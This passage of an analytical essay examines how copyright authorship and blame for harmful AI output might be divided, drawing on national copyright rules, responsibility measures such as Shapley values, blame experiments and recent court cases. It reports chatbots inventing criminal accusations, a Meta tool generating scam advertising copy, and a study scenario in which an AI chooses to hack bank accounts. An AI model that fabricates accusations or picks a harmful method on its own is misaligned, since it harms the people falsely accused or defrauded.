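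Japan's guidance of May 2024 calls for a case-by-case decision that considers the amount and content of the instructions, the number of attempts, the choice among outputs and any later human changes. The American test treats instructions, repeated attempts and choosing among outputs as insufficient on their own. Italy's Law 132/2025, the amendment at issue in the Genoa case, sets no number of prompts or hours that would prove an author's intellectual work, and the judge in that case did not accept six prompts as proof.

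The United Kingdom has an unusual rule from 1988 that protects works a computer generates without a human author. It treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for the work as its author, who could be the user who typed the prompt or the company that built the system. When the government reviewed the rule in 2021, no court had applied it to AI. The government kept it then but has since proposed repealing it.

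The table shows how these rules might apply to an image that someone made with hundreds of prompts and didn't edit. The answers outside the United States are predictions, because the rulings and guidance there don't deal with exactly these facts.

| Country | What matters most | Would the image have copyright? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Human control over expression | No, on the Office's view |
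| China | Creative choices, and records that prove them | Possibly, if the creator kept the records |
| Japan | Instructions, attempts, selection and changes | Possibly |
| Italy | The author's intellectual work | Uncertain |
| United Kingdom | Who made the necessary arrangements | Probably, while the 1988 rule remains |

Such differences arose over a real picture, "Suryast". India's copyright office registered it in 2020 and listed the AI tool as a co-author, but apparently had second thoughts and issued a notice of withdrawal a year later. The US Copyright Office issued its final refusal in 2023. The picture and its history were the same in both countries, but the officials disagreed about what counted as authorship.

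### Yes or no, part by part

The American test is a threshold applied to each part of a work, where an examiner decides whether a human contributed enough expression to be that part's author. Suppose one comic book has 100 AI-generated images with human-written captions, and another has 95 hand-drawn images and five AI-generated ones. Both artists could register their comics after disclaiming the AI images. Neither certificate would show what percentage of the comic was human-made, although the second artist drew far more of the images.

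Judging each part separately avoids one problem with Xie and colleagues' information-based score, which rises for a whole article when someone adds meaningless strings. An examiner could treat the strings as a separate part, so adding them wouldn't make anyone the author of the remaining text.

But the test counts only contributions to the expression. In version A of the forum post, the user supplied the accusation against Brandt. Copyright doesn't protect claims of fact, however, and the model replaced most of his wording. Even if a single sentence were long enough for copyright, he might have no more right to it than the user in version B, who supplied no accusation. The test might still be suitable for assigning blame, but a court couldn't use it to determine where the accusation came from.

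Effort doesn't count either. Kashtanova used hundreds or thousands of prompts and got no copyright in the images of *Zarya of the Dawn*, while a hand drawing and a short prompt were enough for copyright in part of "Rose Enigma". The rule makes sense for copyright, which rewards creative expression rather than effort. But a person who spent a week steering a model towards a particular result could still reasonably object to being told they had contributed nothing to the image.

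People can also disagree about how the test applies to borderline cases. The Office has not set how much editing makes a person an author, and it acknowledged in Allen's case that it may face closer decisions about what counts as a trivial amount of AI material. Examiners can compare an original drawing with the output, as they did for "Rose Enigma", but they still have to judge how much of the drawing remains visible.

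Evidence may be a greater problem than the threshold. The Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies mostly on the forms and on correspondence with applicants. It has registered thousands of works made with AI, but the accuracy of those registrations depends on the information it receives. Neither Allen's nor Kashtanova's original application disclosed the AI images. Allen's prize attracted press attention, but most applicants don't get that attention, and the Office may never learn about the AI images they leave out.

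### Overstating the human part

The simplest way for an applicant to cheat is to say nothing about AI. They could also admit to using it but exaggerate their editing, for example by claiming to have painted a background that the model generated. A more careful applicant could trace a finished AI image and claim that the tracing came first. The examiner would see human lines in the output, just as in "Rose Enigma", and would need dated files or a production record to discover that the drawing was made afterward.

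Applicants can also withhold evidence without lying. Allen kept his prompts secret, so the Office couldn't compare the last one with the resulting image. It could decide without them, because one of its reasons for refusing his application was that no prompt could have described every detail of such a complex picture. But in a closer case, an examiner would have little to check if the applicant described their prompts favourably and refused to show them.

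The main deterrent is the risk of losing the registration. A court can disregard a certificate if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the U.S. Copyright Office would have refused registration had it known. The Office cites a 2023 case in which a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's work. Lying about an important fact in an application is also a crime, with a fine of up to $2,500.

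The threat is greatest when a copyright is valuable enough to fight over. If an owner sues a company for copying an AI image, the company has a strong reason to look for undisclosed AI use, and it can demand the prompts and editing files. But an owner could collect licence fees for years from people who see the certificate and don't challenge it. The law also excuses honest mistakes, including mistakes about what the law requires. An applicant who sincerely believed that 600 prompts made them the author might therefore keep a registration that a deliberate liar would lose, although the Office's published guidance makes this belief harder to defend.

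Some applicants lose much less than others by being honest about their use of AI. Allen could probably have registered his edits by adding a short disclaimer, and an author who uses AI only for a few background images gives up very little by disclosing them. Someone who only typed prompts would lose the entire claim, so they have the most to gain from hiding the AI's part.

The incentive to exaggerate one's part also depends on the country's rules. Britain has no copyright register, but a claimant there may have to show a court who created a work. Under the 1988 rule, a claimant who admits that a computer generated the work may still have a claim, though protection lasts 50 years from when the work was made, instead of the author's life plus 70 years. If Parliament repeals the rule, British claimants will have much more reason to exaggerate.

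## Does a larger share of the work mean a larger share of the blame?

An authorship test can't settle who answers for the damage a text does, because someone who contributed too little to own the text can still be to blame for it. In version B of the post about Brandt, the user typed one neutral line, so he would have no copyright in the sentence the chatbot wrote. But he is plainly answerable for putting a false accusation in front of Brandt's customers. If only authors could be to blame, anyone could avoid blame for publishing a libel by having a model write it.

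The test can fail in the other direction too. Suppose a woman writes a false story about Brandt in her private diary, and a guest photographs the page and posts it. The diarist is the story's only author, but the guest did most of the wrong by posting it.

Someone who favours proportional blame could reply that authorship is the wrong kind of contribution to measure. Perhaps with a better measure, a person who contributed x per cent of an output would be x per cent responsible for its harm.

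### Less credit, but no less blame

In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue that people deserve credit for a good result only if they put in effort, show some talent or make a sacrifice, but can deserve blame for a bad one just by being reckless or negligent. Using a chatbot takes much less effort, so the user earns less credit but has the same duty to be careful. For example, someone who generates a good bicycle repair guide in ten seconds deserves little praise. If he publishes a guide without reading it and it explains the brakes wrongly, he is about as careless as if he had copied it from a stranger.

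If they are right, one percentage can't be used to assign both credit and blame. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes users as "losing on both sides", because they share the credit with the system but keep the responsibility. It proposes that the author be whoever can defend the work, respond to challenges and retract it if necessary. Authorship and blame would then fall on the same person, but a court would have to know who was answerable before it could identify the author.

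Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested the idea on 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Each participant read about a character called Robin, who skims a blog post before publishing it. Depending on the version, Robin wrote the post without AI, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a model trained on Robin's own earlier writing. The post either helped many people or spread harmful disinformation. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

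The table shows how the ratings changed when Robin used the standard model instead of no AI. The figures in brackets are effect sizes (Cohen's *d*), which divide the change by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Country | Credit for the helpful post | Blame for the harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 18.5 points lower (0.74) | 11.4 points higher (0.67) |
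| United States | 24.7 points lower (0.96) | 5.5 points higher, not statistically significant (0.33) |
| China | 11.8 points lower (0.59) | 3.1 points lower, not statistically significant (0.20) |

A programming error spoiled this comparison in Singapore. In the other three countries, Robin got much less credit when using AI, but not significantly less blame. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

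Training the model on Robin's writing restored much of the credit. Robin received 14 to 18 points more credit than with the standard model in the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore, but the 5-point rise in China was not significant. Blame changed little. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* reports a similar effect on credit in two studies with 774 British participants, who gave artists more credit for identical paintings when the AI had learned from the artist's own work.

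The experiment is good evidence that a person's share of the credit can differ from their share of the blame. But Robin was careless in every version, so it doesn't show how people would judge a user who checked the post properly and missed an error. With roughly 80 to 100 people in each group, it could also have failed to detect a small reduction in blame.

People sometimes blame a user for contributing too little. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants judged scenes in which an AI system behaved badly. Many faulted the human for not understanding the system's limits, and participants with more experience using AI often pointed to poor prompting. One said that the person "did not give clear parameters". A contribution score that fell as the prompt got shorter would assign this user less responsibility for giving too little direction, which is what participants blamed the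 user for.

### Who chose the harm?

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) kept the AI's work the same and varied who decided on it. They ran five experiments, with 50 people in the first and about 160 in each of the others. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the AI hacks bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI separately, each from 0 to 100.

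| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

The AI carried out the hack in all three versions, but the user's blame fell by 37 points when he no longer chose the crime. The ratings in each row also add up to well over 100. Participants weren't dividing a fixed amount of blame, so they could blame one party more without blaming the other less.

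Participants also blamed the user differently for the same conduct, depending on who or what else was involved. A different group read that the AI consisted of a language model, which made the plan, and a separate tool, which carried it out. In the version where the AI chose the hacking, the user's average blame fell from 50 to 28. Adding a developer who had skipped the security tests also lowered it. But splitting the AI in two made little difference when the user had ordered the hack himself. A lawyer might therefore be able to reduce the blame on a user who hadn't intended any harm by describing the software as many separate parts.

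These are opinions about a fictional crime, and a philosopher could say the participants were simply inconsistent. Several formal methods instead calculate responsibility from the causes of the harm.

### When everyone is a full cause

An act is a *but-for cause* of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In version B, the user's prompt and the model's invention of the conviction are both but-for causes, because nobody would have read the accusation if either had been missing. The test gives only a yes or a no, so each counts as a full cause, and counting each as 100% gives a total of 200%. If the provider's decision to release the model was also necessary, the total is 300%.

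The test has a well-known problem with harms that have more than one sufficient cause. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, describe two people who carelessly start separate fires. The fires merge and destroy a house, though either would have destroyed it alone. Neither fire was necessary, so strictly applying the test would hold neither person responsible. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, treats both fires as causes. The same problem could arise in Brandt's case if two neighbours independently posted the false story on the same morning and either post alone would have emptied her shop.

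Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with such cases by giving each cause a *degree of responsibility*:

degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0. In version B, the harm depends on both the user and the model, so *k* = 0 and each gets 1. With the two neighbours, someone would have to remove one post before the outcome depended on the other, so *k* = 1 and each gets 1/2.

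Chockler and Halpern illustrate their measure with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters was decisive and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. The degrees add up to 6 in the first election and 11/6 in the second because they measure how close each person came to being decisive, not shares of a fixed total. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the measure predicted how people assigned responsibility within a group better than two simpler models did.

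The degree of responsibility also depends on how someone models the events. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers a forest fire after a lightning strike and a dropped match. If the wood was so wet that the fire needed both, the formula gives each a degree of 1. If either was enough, each gets 1/2. Halpern says there isn't necessarily a "right" model, and he sees an advantage in making people argue openly about which one fits the world better.

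That argument could decide the result in version A, where the user would probably have posted his own clumsy draft without a chatbot. The provider's lawyer would say the harm is that neighbours read an accusation against Brandt, in which case the model made no difference and gets 0. The user's lawyer would say the harm is that they read this particular well-written sentence, in which case the model was necessary and gets 1.

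### Shares that add up to one

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, produces shares with a fixed total. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) use it to divide blame in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*. Their first condition is that the members' shares must add up to the group's whole blame. The second is that a party's share must not depend on its name. The third is that if a party adds at least as much to the blame of every possible group in one case as in a second case, its share in the first must be at least as large as in the second. Young's 1985 proof implies that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions.

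To calculate it, imagine that the parties arrive one at a time. Each new arrival gets whatever harm it adds to what the earlier ones could have done without it. Repeat this for every possible order of arrival and take each party's average. For *n* parties, the same calculation as a formula is

share of party *i* = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (*n* − |S|)! / *n*!] × [v(S) − v(S without *i*)]

The sum covers every group S that includes party *i*. |S| is the number of parties in the group, and v(S) is the harm that group would cause by itself. (Friedenberg and Halpern instead let v(S) stand for how far the group could have lowered the chance of harm, and at what cost.)

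In version B, neither the user nor the model does any harm alone. Whichever arrives first adds nothing, and the other completes the harm. Each arrives second in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2. The calculation doesn't include the length of the prompt, so the user would still get 1/2 if he had typed forty pages.

If the post also needed a newspaper editor's approval, the three parties could arrive in six orders. Each would come last in two of those orders, so each would get 1/3. The formula gives the same answer because only the full group does any harm, which leaves one term, 2! × 0!/3! = 2/6. With *n* necessary parties, each gets 1/*n*.

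| Case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties, both needed | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Two parties, either enough | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Three parties, all needed | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| Three parties, any two enough | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |

The last row fits another example from the Restatement, in which three people carelessly lean on a parked car and send it over an edge. The Shapley value is the same in the first two rows, although they differ in a way that seems important for blame. Either party could have prevented the harm alone when both were needed to cause it, but not when either was enough.

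The shares also depend on how many parties someone counts. Suppose the company behind the chatbot rents its model from another company. If a court counts the two companies separately, and both were necessary, the user's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If it also counts a search company and a hosting company, his share falls to 1/5, though he did the same thing. The user would therefore want to name every supplier, while the provider would want the court to treat the companies as one and to count the person who typed the prompt, the editor and the newspaper separately.

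A weighted version of the Shapley value can give some parties more weight than others. Ferey and Dehez (2016) show in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* that it corresponds to the two steps in the Restatement, where a court divides the damage first by causation and then by responsibility. If the user and the provider were both necessary and the court gave the user three times the provider's weight, the user would bear 3/4 of the damage and the provider 1/4. But the court would have to choose those weights by judging how badly each had behaved, the judgment that measuring contributions was supposed to make easier.

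Some critics think it is misguided to divide blame into shares. In 1968 the philosopher David Cooper, whom Friedenberg and Halpern discuss, compared collective responsibility to a stew. The taste comes from the way the ingredients combine, and no ingredient supplies a particular percentage of it. Cooper would probably deny that a group's blame must always divide among its members. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) raises a more practical objection, that the Shapley value may assign more blame to those who contribute more to a task. It would be odd to blame a colleague most because she had done most of the work. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) suggests that such values can still rank causes by importance, though a particular value may mean nothing by itself.

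### Knowledge, intention and the power to prevent

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions, and they say moral judgments seem to need both. They account for what people know with a separate measure, the *degree of blame*. It is the average degree of responsibility a person would have across the situations they thought possible beforehand, weighted by how likely they thought each one.

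Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten in which one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. But if each thought there was a one-in-ten chance of having the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. They also describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if we go by what he believed, but much higher if we go by what he should have known.

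The same choice arises for the user in version B. Suppose, using invented numbers, that his post was decisive and that he thought there was a 2% chance the chatbot's claim about Brandt was false, while a sensible person would have put the chance at 30%. His degree of blame is 0.02 if we use his own estimate and 0.3 if we use the sensible person's. The prompt, the reply and the post are identical in both calculations, so a court could not determine from any record of them which number to use.

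Intention can widen the gap between blame and contribution. Suppose a user types "Write a lie that will ruin Ida Brandt", and the model makes up the stolen bikes and the prison sentence. He wrote only eight words, but few people would blame him less because the model made up the details. Now suppose a reporter writes a careful article of 2,000 words and asks a model to fix the commas. The model adds a false conviction, and she publishes the article without rereading it. She contributed far more to her article than he did to his lie, but what she did wrong is far less serious.

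Nguyen and colleagues tested how such factors affect mock jurors. They adapted a theory by Malle and colleagues, in which blame for an accident depends on whether a person caused it, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. Jurors answered yes-or-no questions about these factors and then divided the fault in percentages. Their answers predicted fairly well which party they would blame more, but predicted the size of the shares poorly. When a juror's answers put one party above another, that party received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of cases, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. When a juror gave identical answers about two parties, their shares were within 10 points of each other in only 37% of cases, compared with 27% at random.

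### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. People are normally held responsible for what they can control. If neither the maker nor the operator of a machine can predict what it will learn to do, it may be unfair to hold either responsible for the result, and the machine can't take responsibility itself. Version B looks like such a case, because the user didn't ask for an accusation and nobody at the company decided to accuse Brandt.

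In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite mistake, where a person takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Elish called such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person's blame protects the system and the company behind it. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* similarly argues that the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" shifts the work of checking to users, while the product's confident tone encourages them to trust it.

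For example, one of Nguyen and colleagues' jurors first gave 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. After learning that an AI system can't legally be at fault, the juror gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share of the fault fell, even though the 15% that had to be reassigned was first given to the company's own product.

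Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that a common reply to the responsibility gap is that existing moral and legal standards can trace responsibility back to the people who design and control a system. This seems largely right for version B. The user could have checked what the model wrote before posting it, even though he couldn't control it. The company could foresee that its chatbot would sometimes invent crimes, though not this particular accusation. The gap is more worrying when no person sees the output before it does harm. Carro and Lagnado found that their participants still held the developer responsible when the AI had chosen the crime itself. This shows that people are willing to assign responsibility in such cases, but not that they assign it fairly.

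Proportional shares can remedy the moral crumple zone only if they measure control, so that a person with little control gets a small share. In version B, the user's Shapley value is 1/2, and an information-based score could also credit him with half of the sentence for supplying Brandt's name and street. Even control over release can be misleading, because an employee who has to approve 400 chatbot posts an hour has the final say on every post but no real chance to check any.

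### The best case for percentages

Courts do divide responsibility by percentage. Under *contributory negligence*, a victim who was even 1% at fault for a loss recovers nothing. Under *comparative negligence*, the court subtracts the victim's share, so the same victim would recover $99,000 of a $100,000 loss. Although the percentage may be rough, this is much fairer than denying the victim any recovery.

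Courts can also use percentages to divide damages among wrongdoers. Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full amount from any one defendant, who can then demand *contribution*, or repayment of the others' shares. Without a way to set those shares, whichever defendant the victim sued would bear the entire loss. Ferey and Dehez propose the Shapley value as a benchmark for contribution claims. Under a 2026 Colorado law on automated decisions, courts in certain discrimination cases also assign relative shares of fault to a system's developers and deployers.

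A defender of proportional shares can also appeal to fairness between the wrongdoers. If damages are meant to make people repair the losses they wrongly caused, it seems excessive to charge one person for the part that someone else wrongly caused.

These are strong arguments for dividing responsibility, but the percentages are shares of fault, and a person who did 90% of the work carefully can have none. A jury first asks whether each party was careless and whether that carelessness led to the loss. It then compares how serious the failures were. Evidence of who introduced the accusation against Brandt would help, but the jury would weigh it together with what each party knew and could have prevented.

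Dividing by percentage also causes a problem when one party can't pay its share, even if the percentages are right. Suppose a court applies these rules to Brandt's loss of $100,000 and finds the user 60% at fault and the provider 40%, but the user has only $10,000. Under several liability, Brandt gets $10,000 from the user and $40,000 from the provider, and bears the other half of the loss herself. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the remaining $90,000 from the provider, which is then unlikely to recover the extra $50,000 from the user.

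Dividing liability into shares can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Van Velthoven and van Wijck note in *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation* that this division tends to be inefficient when several causes jointly produce a harm. Suppose a harm will cost $10,000 and either of two parties could prevent it for $6,000. Prevention is worthwhile, but if each party expects to pay half of the damages, neither will spend $6,000 to save $5,000 unless they agree to split the cost.

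Small differences in the percentages can also have large effects, because many American states attach thresholds to them. Under one common rule, a victim who is 49% at fault for a $100,000 loss recovers $51,000, and a victim who is 50% at fault recovers nothing. Pennsylvania has a 60% threshold for joint and several liability. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares because an employer is responsible for its employee's share. The total of 64% passed the threshold, which made the employer liable for the full damages.

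## How have courts divided responsibility for harmful output?

American juries regularly divide fault by percentage, as the jury did in *Spencer v. Johnson*. But the judges who ruled on AI-generated lyrics, music, search summaries and advertisements in 2025 and 2026 didn't work out anyone's share. The plaintiffs sued the company, which usually replied that someone else was responsible for the output, and the judge had to decide whether the company was responsible for it at all.

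### Simple prompts and provoked outputs

GEMA, a German organisation that licenses music and collects royalties for songwriters, found in tests that ChatGPT could reproduce its members' lyrics, sometimes with small changes. It sued OpenAI over nine songs, and OpenAI argued that whoever types a prompt is responsible for the result.

The Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI on 11 November 2025. It held the company liable for the outputs because the company controlled the process (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). The court accepted that control could pass to a user who "provoked" an output, but not through simple prompts like GEMA's, one of which asked for the chorus of the German hit "Atemlos".

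That prompt named the song, and the model produced the lyrics. Version B of the post about Brandt is similar, because the user supplied a name and the model supplied the harmful words. The user in version B has an even better argument against being held responsible than GEMA's testers would have had, because they asked for the text that infringed the songwriters' rights, while he asked only for a sentence about a bicycle shop.

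GEMA's next case, against the song generator Suno, tested how much a user can do before a prompt stops counting as simple. GEMA sued over the music of six well-known works. Its employees and lawyers had entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* reports that it took 176 identical prompts to get the disputed version of "Atemlos", 124 for "Big in Japan", and between four and 14 for the others. According to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*, Suno argued that GEMA had broken the link between Suno and the outputs by using complex prompts and refining them over many attempts.

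The court rejected this argument on 31 July 2026. It considered the prompts simple and open-ended because they didn't specify any melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement, and it held that repetition alone hadn't steered the outputs. Suno had chosen the training recordings and built the models that memorised the songs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* predicts that the finding about repetition will be a focus on appeal.

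The judges considered only the disputed part of each output. The sung words came from GEMA's prompts, so an information-based score for the whole song could attribute much of it to GEMA. But GEMA had sued over the music, and its prompts contained no music. Scoring each part separately, as Amin and colleagues advise, would help here too.

Suno's argument has some force, because the lyrics and title in GEMA's prompts identified the song to imitate. Without them, the tune might never have appeared, so the prompts were probably a but-for cause of each output. But the court apparently thought that identifying a song is different from supplying its melody.

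The U.S. Copyright Office reasons in much the same way when it compares repeated prompts to rolling dice. Someone who enters the same prompt 176 times may therefore neither hold copyright in the result nor be responsible for it. That makes less sense for blame than for copyright. Suppose a user keeps asking for sentences about Brandt until one calls her a thief, and then posts it. He chose the accusation even though he never steered the model. The Munich court didn't have to consider such a user, because GEMA's side had typed the prompts to collect evidence.

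The 176 prompts did help Suno against another of GEMA's claims. One right GEMA relied on covers works that people can access at a time they choose, and the court doubted that someone who has to enter the same prompt up to 176 times can do that. GEMA won under a broader right instead, so the number of attempts affected which right Suno had infringed but not who was responsible. The judgment isn't final, and an appeal in the OpenAI case is pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

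### Business models and safeguards

A case before the Court of Justice of the European Union could set a rule for every EU country. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google because its Gemini chatbot had reused articles from the publisher's websites. Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case* explains that the Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether the provider is responsible when the chatbot reproduces an article in response to a user's prompt.

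Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges of the Court of Justice of the EU, proposed a test on 3 November 2026. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken suitable measures to counter the use credibly and effectively. The opinion isn't binding, and the judges have yet to rule.

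This test depends much less on the user than the Munich court's does. A judge could apply it without a transcript, by examining what the provider sells and how well its safeguards work, though both parts leave room for argument. Summarising the news is plainly part of Gemini's business. If a court applied the test to a case like Brandt's, the safeguards would probably matter more, because inventing crimes isn't part of any chatbot's business model, even though providers know that it sometimes happens.

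Gemini also invented details in Like Company's main example, in which a user asked for a summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the chatbot described a 25-metre pool and the objections of critics, neither of which was in the article. Szpunar thought the example probably didn't infringe the publisher's right, which protects the way an article expresses the news but not the facts in it. Invented details don't copy anyone's expression, so someone harmed by them needs a different kind of claim, such as defamation.

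### "Known for dubious business practices"

Another chamber of the Munich court considered a case that closely resembles Brandt's. Google puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many of its search results. When people searched for a Munich publishing house or its subsidiary together with the word "scam", the summary described the company as "known for dubious business practices" and listed subscription traps and other alleged misconduct. The system had confused the publishers with other companies, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*.

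On 28 May 2026 the court issued a preliminary injunction that prohibits Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Google can appeal. German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation, as Oxford Law Blogs (2026) explains. The court refused to treat the summaries in this way. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives its reasons:

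- The summaries are in Google's own words.
- They contained claims that appeared in none of the sources.
- If the ordinary search-engine rule applied, victims of such claims would have no remedy.

The websites that Google cited hadn't made the accusations, so the publishers couldn't sue those websites either. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* adds that the court compared the summaries to newspaper teasers. A newspaper is liable for a teaser that readers can understand without reading the article.

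UTS (2026) notes that Google's autocomplete feature suggested the word "scam", which weakens any argument Google could have made that the searcher introduced the suspicion by typing it. A record of the search might still show "scam" as the user's input. An information-based score could then attribute part of the accusation to the user, even though Google's software would have supplied both the suspicion and the confirmation.

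If a chatbot told a customer that Brandt had gone to prison, the Munich reasoning would apply almost directly. Version B adds a user who copied the sentence to a forum. The provider could then have to answer for composing the accusation, and the user for spreading it. A court could order both to stop without working out their shares of responsibility, because each can fully obey an injunction. It would need those shares only if it had to divide damages between them.

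The court's reasoning for holding Google liable is weaker for version A. The model's wording might still count as the provider's own, but the court's other two reasons would not apply, because the accusation came from the user and Brandt could sue him.

In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for the provider in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist found out that this was untrue and didn't publish it. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen the warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes, wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. It also held that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that the answer had harmed him.

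Brandt would have a stronger case than Walters in some respects. Her neighbours read the accusation on a forum, without any warning about chatbots, and she lost customers. The provider could reply that its warning reached the person who needed it, and that he ignored it when he posted the sentence without checking it. The result could depend on whether the judge attributes the harm to what the chatbot told one user or to what that user told the neighbourhood. Brandt would still have to prove that the provider was at fault, which neither version of the post shows.

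Proving fault is harder for well-known people, who must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over statements from its AI tools. Google lost a bid to escape the case in July 2026 (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's theory for proving Google's state of mind, which apparently relies on what the chatbot said about Google. That would be weak evidence by itself, because a chatbot that invents facts about Starbuck could also invent facts about Google.

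### Who wrote the advertisement?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act gives online services another defence. Courts can't treat a service, or a person using one, as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The defence isn't available to anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

To decide whether a company helped develop illegal content, courts often look for a *material contribution* to what makes it illegal. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court explained that a website keeps its immunity if it corrects the spelling in a user's message. It loses that immunity if it deletes the word "not" from a message that someone "did not steal the artwork", because the edit turns an innocent message into a libel.

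A contribution therefore doesn't have to be large to be material. Deleting a single word can be enough, even though correcting a hundred spelling mistakes isn't. Under this test, the provider in version A would probably keep its immunity because the model only tidied up the user's accusation. In version B, the model added the accusation, which is at least as serious as deleting "not".

On 24 March 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, decided two cases about scam advertisements on Meta's platforms. The scammers promoted cheap Chinese shares to push up the price before selling their own. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated some of the false text and images. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, they alleged that Meta's algorithms had helped spread advertisements the scammers had made. Seeborg denied Meta immunity in *Bouck* and granted it in *Suddeth*.

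Baran, Kim and Halberstadter describe an example that the judge used in *Bouck*. A scammer asks for an advertisement that promises astronomical weekly returns, and Meta's tool produces lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and an offer of steady weekly income from "our proven system". The judge accepted that the scammers had inspired this language but regarded it as Meta's creation.

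The example combines features of versions A and B. The scammer supplied the promise of huge returns, and the tool made it more persuasive, much as the chatbot reworded the accusation in version A. But the tool also added a false claim about a "proven system", like the invented conviction in version B. Seeborg didn't need to separate the rewording from the new claim. A court that treats all new wording as the company's creation could hold a provider responsible even for version A.

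Baran and colleagues question this approach. They argue that generative AI could be compared to the tools protected in earlier decisions, which work the same way whether or not the user has a lawful purpose. They also point out that the judge could have denied immunity by finding a material contribution, without calling Meta the creator. The difference can matter later in a case because some claims against the creator of a false advertisement don't require proof that it knew about the fraud or intended to further it. Plaintiffs generally have to prove one or the other to show that a company aided a fraud.

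The judge also considered what Meta should have known, and thought that even a quick look at the advertisement would have raised suspicion. Meta replied that software had reviewed it. He answered that the company couldn't plead ignorance just because it had given the job to a program. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises him for dealing so quickly with the question of when a machine "knows" something. The criticism is fair, but accepting Meta's argument would reward companies for removing people from their review process.

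The two rulings are limited evidence about measuring contribution, because Seeborg decided both at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. He didn't have to find out how the scammers had made either set of advertisements. The plaintiffs in *Suddeth* might have got further if they had made the same allegations about AI tools, even if they couldn't have proved them later.

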